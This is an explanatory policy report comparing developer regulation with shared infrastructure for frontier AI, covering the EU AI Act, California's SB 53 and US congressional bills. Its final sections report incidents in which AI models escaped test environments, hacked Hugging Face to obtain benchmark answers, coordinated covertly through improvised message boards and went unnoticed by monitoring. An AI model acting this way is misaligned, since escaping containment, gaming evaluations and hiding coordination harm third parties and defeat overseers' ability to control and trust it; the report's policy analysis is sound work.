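# Governing advanced AI by regulating developers or by building shared infrastructure: safety, innovation and the evidence

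## What do the two approaches mean?

Governments have two broad ways of trying to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. They can place legal duties on the companies that develop it, backed by penalties or the power to block a release. They can also make safe conduct cheaper or easier by building shared infrastructure, such as public computing centres, testing institutes, incident-reporting systems and ways of identifying AI programs that act on a user's behalf. This report calls the first approach "regulation-based" and the second "infrastructure-based". Neither is a legal term, and most real programmes contain some of each.

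### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The models that qualify change as the technology advances. When Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of frontier models in 2023, they suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) also describes the frontier as the limit of what a government can know, because the people who know most about the newest models work inside private companies and must keep those companies' information confidential.

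Thresholds of this kind often rely on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Compute is convenient for lawmakers because a developer knows the figure before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to risk. In the law-review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that the criteria for registering a model may not track the risk it poses.

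An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, OpenAI wants evaluations to cover a model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work, and the resulting risk from the deployed system. Pre-release testing is evaluation by someone outside the company before the public can use the model. Government bodies that do this work are called testing institutes, and they include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes have no accepted test for some dangers. Khan (2026), in a commentary on OpenAI's proposal with the same title, points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control over an AI system, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI.

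In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients are harmed in a way the developer may never have considered. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for detecting dangerous biological knowledge in a model is close to a public good. Every developer can use it, so no single developer has much reason to pay for it.

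The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, calls the current form of this problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they respond early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait.

### Who acts, who pays, who is compelled

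The two approaches usually differ in who must act, who pays, and whether anyone is compelled. OpenAI proposes legally requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance with safety requirements. The developer would have to both arrange the audit and pay for it. The National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power, is an example of shared infrastructure. A federal agency runs it, taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and nobody has to use it. In *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball cites the official planners' estimate of that cost, $2.6 billion over six years.

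Who pays is the least reliable guide of the three. A legislature could pay for audits out of taxes, or charge developers a fee to fund a public testing institute, without changing what the audits or the institute do.

Whether a policy is compulsory matters more, and its wording does not always settle that. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provides for government review of frontier models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but backed by "significant institutional architecture", including secret benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April 2026 amount to a licensing regime in practice. What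 happens to a company that declines to take part is therefore a better test of compulsion than the policy's label.

### Kinds of regulation

Guha and colleagues sort proposals for AI rules into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Liability also belongs on the list, and registration fits better under infrastructure because a register need not impose any standard of conduct. That leaves four kinds of regulation: disclosure, auditing, liability and licensing.

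Disclosure duties require a developer to publish information or file it with the state, typically about its safety policy, test results and any serious incidents. Khan considers this the easiest kind of rule to set up, because companies already publish such documents and lawmakers can copy the format. The weakness is that the company writes the report and decides what to black out as a trade secret or a security risk, so somebody in government has to be able to tell whether a filing is complete.

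An audit duty adds an outside check, but how much this helps depends on what the auditor may examine. Khan notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good or the published report is complete. Guha and colleagues add that it is difficult to find criteria that auditors can apply uniformly and to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine.

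Liability works differently because it need not prescribe any precautions. A court orders a developer to pay for harm after the event, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand. How careful depends partly on safe harbours, which protect developers from liability if they meet a stated condition. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for federal testing to prevent harm, rather than a system that relies mainly on accountability afterwards. The company's June proposal does keep liability for severe harms and rejects blanket safe harbours, but only in a single principle. Khan thinks the other duties will have little force until someone turns that principle into a workable standard.

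Licensing is the strictest of the four. A developer may not release a model, or in some versions even train one, until an authority approves it. This requires an authority that is able to judge whether a model should be approved. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a short version of the Guha article, estimates that a dedicated agency and clear standards for approval would take months, if not years, to establish. It also warns that licensing could burden developers with few resources the most and leave the market to a few rich ones.

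A disclosure rule requires the state to read what developers report, while a licensing rule requires it to decide whether a model is safe enough. This difference matters because an objection to licensing does not necessarily apply to disclosure. Critics sometimes treat all these forms of regulation as one thing. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, lists licensing, transparency mandates, audits and expanded liability as parts of a single regulatory onslaught.

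### Kinds of infrastructure

Public compute and models are the most tangible kind of shared infrastructure. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define public AI as publicly accessible AI models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. They imagine several forms, such as a public option for language models based on public banking, a national AI agency resembling a national health service, or library-like organisations that offer access to many models. Shared computing power for researchers also belongs here.

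Shared testing and reporting covers testing institutes, common evaluation methods, and channels for companies and governments to learn about each other's incidents. Knight, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* (2026), adds networks where countries with similar problems can compare experiments and failures as they happen.

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as buying goods online, instead of only answering questions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. Its functions are to trace actions to an agent or its user, shape agents' interactions with others, and detect and remedy harm. Examples include an identity system for agents and a mechanism for reversing mistaken payments.

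Legal infrastructure is Hadfield's term for the rules, institutions and processes through which a society produces and applies its specific rules. Land registries and company registers are old examples. Legal infrastructure consists of law, but Chan and colleagues, whose senior authors include Hadfield, explicitly exclude laws from agent infrastructure. What a writer means by saying that infrastructure can do without regulation therefore depends on which kind of infrastructure they have in mind.

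The usual answers to the three questions run as follows, though any particular law or programme can depart from them.

| Kind | Who must act | Who usually pays | Is anyone compelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developer | Developer | Yes, to report |
| Audit | Developer and outside auditor | Developer | Yes, to submit to checks |
| Liability | Developer, by its own choice of precautions | Developer or its insurer | Yes, to pay for harm |
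| Licensing | Developer and approving authority | Both | Yes, to wait for approval |
| Public compute and models | Public body | Taxpayers | No |
| Shared testing and reporting | Testing institute and participating companies | Taxpayers, with some company effort | Varies |
| Agent infrastructure | Developers, online platforms, standards bodies | Builders and users | Usually not |
| Legal infrastructure | Legislature, public agency, those who must register | Taxpayers and registrants | Usually yes |

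### Drivers and roads

Chan and colleagues compare AI agents to human drivers to explain how something outside an AI system can make its conduct safer. Accidents can be reduced by training drivers or by changing what surrounds them, with traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and camera-enforced speed limits. A roundabout, for example, bends the path of every car, so drivers slow down whatever their skill or mood.

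The counterpart for AI agents might be a separate entrance to a website for agent traffic. If a malicious program started to spread from agent to agent, the site's operator could close that entrance and leave the one for human visitors open. This would limit the damage agents could do without changing how they behave. Certification would work similarly. If other parties refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn users about insecure sites, developers have a reason to add those safeguards.

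Driver training in this comparison represents changes to the AI system itself, such as training a model further or filtering the data it learns from. Chan and colleagues call these changes system-level interventions and regard them as often complementary to infrastructure. The comparison is not between regulation and infrastructure, because law can support either approach. A state can require driving lessons, and it can also build roundabouts. Speed cameras, which are on the road side of the comparison, would achieve little without a legal limit and a fine.

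The comparison therefore supports the modest claim that a change in surroundings can change how an actor behaves, even if the actor stays the same. It gives no reason to think that surroundings can replace rules, and Chan and colleagues do not suggest that they can. They describe agent infrastructure as "a platform for policies and norms" and note that a system for tying agents to their users does not settle who is liable for what the agents do.

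### The case for building and the case for binding

Despite their paper's title, Vincent and colleagues present public AI as both an alternative and a complement to regulation. It is an alternative to an economy in which a few private firms, regulated or not, run almost all powerful models. It complements regulation because officials who have built and run a model understand what they regulate, and the authors see no replacement for that experience. They concede that building has drawbacks that direct regulation avoids. A public model risks irrelevance if it can't compete with private ones, and the public body that offers it may be liable for what it does.

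Ball, who later served as main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, makes the case more sharply in the Hyperdimensional essay. Ball argues that government has much to do, but more in building than in "telling developers what to do". The things to build include digital systems for payments, identity verification and data privacy, better government purchasing, and computing power for public research. Drawing on the pacing problem, Ball reasons that attempts to legislate outcomes almost always fail because nobody can foresee how a general-purpose technology will spread. Ball is sceptical of most regulation but does not reject all of it, and by June 2026 was speaking favourably of state transparency laws and of independent organisations that verify companies' claims, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

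Advocates of regulation start from externalities and competitive pressure. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on AI in cities, states that AI systems create externalities which individual users, agencies and vendors do not take into account. Competition makes this worse. A company that delays a release for three months of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, even if each would accept the delay provided the other did too. Chan and colleagues write that competitive pressures in AI development "likely lead to underinvestment in safety", citing earlier theoretical work rather than measurements of their own. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues for outside checks by analogy with company accounts, which outside auditors check because the company has too much at stake to grade itself. Some developers have helped to make the case for regulation. People at OpenAI, Google DeepMind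 and Microsoft co-wrote the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023).

A developer left to itself may skip a precaution that would benefit society. Let c be the precaution's cost to the developer, b the developer's own gain from it (fewer failures, a better reputation), and e the gain to everyone else. Society benefits whenever c < b + e, but the developer takes the precaution only when c < b. It therefore skips a beneficial precaution when b < c < b + e. Competition can push a precaution into that range, because sales lost to a less careful rival add to c.

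Infrastructure mainly lowers c, for instance by supplying a ready-made test. Regulation adds a penalty. If the fine is F and the authority detects a breach with probability q, a developer that weighs only money complies when c < b + qF. An advocate of regulation can say that a free test does not make up for sales lost to a faster rival, while a rule that binds all competitors removes that part of the cost. An advocate of infrastructure can reply that q is close to zero where nobody can measure what the law forbids. Knight, who leads the Siegel Family Endowment, a US foundation, argues similarly that even well-designed regulations can be difficult to implement without independent capacity to evaluate models. Both points can be true, and the balance between them probably differs from one danger to the next.

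### Two cases that belong to both

The register that Hadfield proposes is called infrastructure and, like a land registry, is meant to let the state know what exists. It is also plainly regulation, because it would compel developers and buyers to act. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them and disclose, in confidence, what they know of the models' capabilities and risks, with penalties for fraud or omission. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, and the state could halt its use by suspending the entry. The register would not set a safety standard or require any particular test.

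A public test is harder still to classify, because the same test can be part of either approach. Three versions were on offer in the United States during the first ten days of June 2026. The White House order made pre-release review voluntary. OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release, once the institute has the necessary expertise, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails. The laboratory work could be identical in all three, so the legal consequence of the test determines whether the policy is closer to infrastructure or to licensing.

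The middle version also shows how much mandatory testing can depend on the testing institute's capacity. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. If Congress underfunded CAISI, developers would still be legally required to submit their models but could often release them untested.

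## What does regulation require of AI developers?

Laws and bills on frontier AI use six main types of requirement. From lightest to heaviest, a developer may have to publish a safety framework, report incidents, undergo an outside audit, meet a duty of care, obey orders to correct a problem, or withhold a model if the government forbids its release. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that relied mainly on the lighter requirements, while the European Union (EU) could already force a model off its market. Congress was considering several bills that would let the US government block a model, but had passed none of them.

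### From publication to prohibition

A safety framework is a developer's own account of the dangerous capabilities it looks for in a model, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Courts can therefore enforce the framework, but the developer still decides most of what goes in it. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would narrow that freedom by giving a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework.

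SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both concern "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Many separate frauds would not qualify, even if their combined losses exceeded $1 billion.

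Incident reporting tells the state about trouble that a framework failed to prevent. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of reportable incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output, or theft of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this

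A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if lives were in imminent danger. The 72 hours would begin only when the developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly might never reach that point. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report. A late report could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation.

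An outside auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require both for the biggest companies. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check compliance. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence, to report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate.

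The developer would still choose and pay both auditors. To protect their independence, the bill bars a compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars payment that depends on the result. A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. But it would be immune from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so it would mainly risk losing its licence and damaging its reputation.

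Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent harm but lets it choose them. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with such a duty in September, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The senators had not published the bill's text,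 so the penalty for a breach was unknown.

The FRONTIER Act defines a test for its licensed assessors to judge whether precautions are reasonable. Precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The average loss is $500 million a year, so a model with benefits of $1 billion a year would pass on a simple comparison of averages. The test therefore allows more risk for more useful models. The definition also doesn't specify whose benefits count or how an assessor should value a death.

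The European Commission, the EU's executive, can issue binding corrective orders, which tell a developer to fix a specific problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a softer procedure, in which a verification organisation recommends changes and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The organisation then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the opinion. The bill sets a fine for failing to respond, but none for a response that the organisation finds inadequate. It leaves the question of when correction becomes mandatory to federal regulations.

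The government's power to block a model can take several forms, which differ in what happens while the government decides. Licensing keeps the model off the market until the decision is made. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under an emergency power, the developer may release the model, but an official can halt it. The FRONTIER Act follows this design, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A full written finding would allow a 90-day suspension, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could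 cost $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

A third design, used in a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, requires the government to persuade a judge before it can stop anything.

### The law in force in Europe

The EU's AI Act has bound developers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

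The Act states these duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out steps and deadlines for meeting them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI cites American companies' signatures on the Code as evidence of international coordination, though Meta declined to sign.

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Models that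 were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's delay to its high-risk rules concerns a different part of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed moving most of those rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The proposal did not postpone the duties on developers of systemic-risk models.

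### The law in force in American states

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish its framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

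Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It requires no outside audit and gives no official the power to stop a release, so much depends on how California reviews the filings. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California's choices will also affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

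New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its core requirements are much the same, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois is the latest of the three states to legislate. Its legislature had just passed SB 315 when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft in June. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed the bill as enacted and described all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. OpenAI regards this similarity as a consensus that Congress could adopt nationwide. Much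 of the dispute in Congress has been about whether a federal law should override the state laws.

### The proposals in Congress

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released their first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft in June. Most of its duties resembled California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the 15-day reporting deadline. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, it would have added licensed auditors and fines of up to $1 million a day, and provided $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing institute. Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting violations could have won reinstatement and double back pay. The summary lists no power to block a model.

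The draft would also have pre-empted state law by barring states, for three years, from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI model development. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this turned the existing floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

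The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and the House referred it to committee as H.R. 9925 on the 23rd, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The new bill contained the emergency power and shortened the general reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It also added development spending to the size test. This would cover a company that invests heavily before it sells much, but a laboratory with revenue below $50 million would still fall outside the "large" tier however much it spent.

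The July bill narrowed pre-emption to state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover those subjects, so the narrower clause would still have displaced much of their content. The bill also omitted the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. It let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially but did not protect employees who report that their company broke the law.

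In October *Politico* published the bill Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete for clients by offering cheap, undemanding audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

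Hashim criticizes the bill but says its provisions on company security, failures of containment and the automation of AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. There is also an argument for involving a judge, since an official who can halt a model could misuse that power against a company the government dislikes. The FRONTIER Act addresses that concern with a hearing and court review after the order takes effect. Under Anthropic's version, the model would stay available while the department made its case, which matters most in the emergencies the power is meant for. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

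Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". Jacobs calls the proposal a floor that states may build on. By 4 December the sponsors had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues find that none of the three would now pre-empt stronger state laws, and they consider the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive.

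| Proposal | Outside check | How the government could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June | Licensed auditors | No such power in the sponsors' summary | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Annual auditor; licensed assessor for the largest developers | Order by the commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | Overrides frontier safety laws; the later revision spares stronger ones |
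| Senate duty-of-care draft, September | In dispute | Government decision that the company can challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Self-certified evaluators | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides frontier safety laws and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Yes, by outside reviewers | Emergency authority | Lets states go further |
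| MONITOR Act, December | Federal evaluation | Refusal of approval before release | Spares stronger laws |

### One release under three sets of rules

A hypothetical American developer has earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years. It wants to release a model in California and the EU on 1 March 2027, after training it with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On 11 March it discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights, though nobody has been hurt. On 20 March an assessor concludes that the stolen model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

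The table shows how the EU rules, SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act apply to the release, assuming Congress had passed that Act early enough for all its duties to be in force.

| Stage | EU | California | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Keep a framework on the company's website | Keep a framework online, file a yearly registration and retain a licensed assessor |
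| Before release | Have a framework ready by 15 February; test the model, normally with outside evaluators | Assess catastrophic risk as the framework provides | Assess catastrophic risk; give the assessor access on request |
| 1 March: release | Give the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
| 11 March: theft discovered | Report by 16 March | No report due, because nobody has died or suffered injury | Report by 14 March |
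| 20 March: assessor finds imminent risk | The Commission may evaluate the model and require its restriction or withdrawal | No power to stop the model | The assessor must alert the commerce secretary by 23 March, and the secretary may suspend the model |
| Afterwards | Fine of up to 3% of turnover if the company disobeys | Penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 | An order of 24 March lapses by 8 May; a final order from that day lapses by 6 August unless renewed |

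In all three columns the company can release the model on 1 March without anyone's permission, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would need approval first. The EU may receive the full report after the release, because the Code allows a delay of up to 15 working days for a company that acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so the government could act before anyone is hurt, although suspending the developer's service would not recover the stolen copy.

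### What the companies ask for

The developers disagree most about blocking power. Anthropic's published framework would give that power to a new agency. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic also favours assigning assessors to companies at random, and accepts pre-emption only by a federal law at least as strong as its own proposals. That position is hard to reconcile with the leaked bill, which uses self-certified evaluators and requires a court order.

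OpenAI would make testing by CAISI compulsory but give it no power to block a model. In its June blueprint, the company also proposes mandatory incident reports, security requirements for model weights and protection for whistleblowers. Under this plan, Congress would build on the state laws and then pre-empt those that address the same frontier risks.

Microsoft's stated position is the most demanding of developers, but it is also the oldest. Pielemeier and colleagues take it from a 2023 blueprint, in which the company supported a new regulator that would license the release of powerful models and the data centres used to train them. Developers would also give advance notice of large training runs.

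Meta rejects review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead. He proposes instead that companies give the government models that are still in training, along with help from technical staff. Officials would see a model earlier than under most of the bills in Congress, but could not use what they learned to delay its release.

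## Does regulating developers make AI safer?

A law on AI developers improves safety only if developers comply, compliance changes what they do, and the change reduces harm. Each step needs its own evidence. A company that publishes its safety framework on time has complied. If the law also leads it to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, its conduct has changed, but the test may not prevent any harm. By December 2026, most of the evidence on frontier AI laws concerned compliance, and it was mixed. Companies had announced changes in conduct that the laws may not have caused, and nobody had shown that the laws had reduced harm.

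### Do developers comply?

Many developers published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none, in the first year of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, when the Commission could not yet enforce them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the missing summaries may not have been due yet, because older models have longer to comply.

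The Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026. It questioned some developers of the most advanced models about security, and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It also contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can ask again and then fine it. The episode suggests that some developers neglect even a simple duty when nobody can penalise them, but it is evidence only about compliance, since a fuller summary would not necessarily have made any model safer.

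Incident reporting has also been inconsistent. Developers must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI reported that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. It filed no formal report on two other incidents, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September.

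In one incident, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers disclosed this and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. In the other incident, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report incidents narrowly, which could be lawful. Either way, the number of reports companies file is a poor guide to the number of incidents.

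The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI violated California's SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework when it released its Astra models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group says it did not. No court has ruled on the allegation, and one complaint can't show how often developers depart from their frameworks. But it does illustrate how mandatory publication can help by giving outsiders a specific promise to check.

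California has taken OpenAI to court over a different matter. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit calls the company a public nuisance. Public nuisance is a long-established legal claim against conduct that endangers the community, and it does not depend on any AI statute.

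SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A developer could therefore have complied with the law's incident rules without telling the state about the most serious known incident of the year. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, says narrowing the law was a mistake.

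### The European investigations and the research exemption

The same problem of reach has arisen in Europe, where the Commission has much stronger powers. The dispute is over when the incidents happened. According to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a benchmark.

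Several copies of the model had been using an internal software distribution tool as a message board to share their discoveries, so a method of escape found by one copy became available to the rest. OpenAI's staff reset the board and closed the vulnerabilities behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring system missed all this. Staff found out roughly two months later, when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage.

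Anthropic separately disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU.

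In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 55's duties to report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity apply to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026)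 argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

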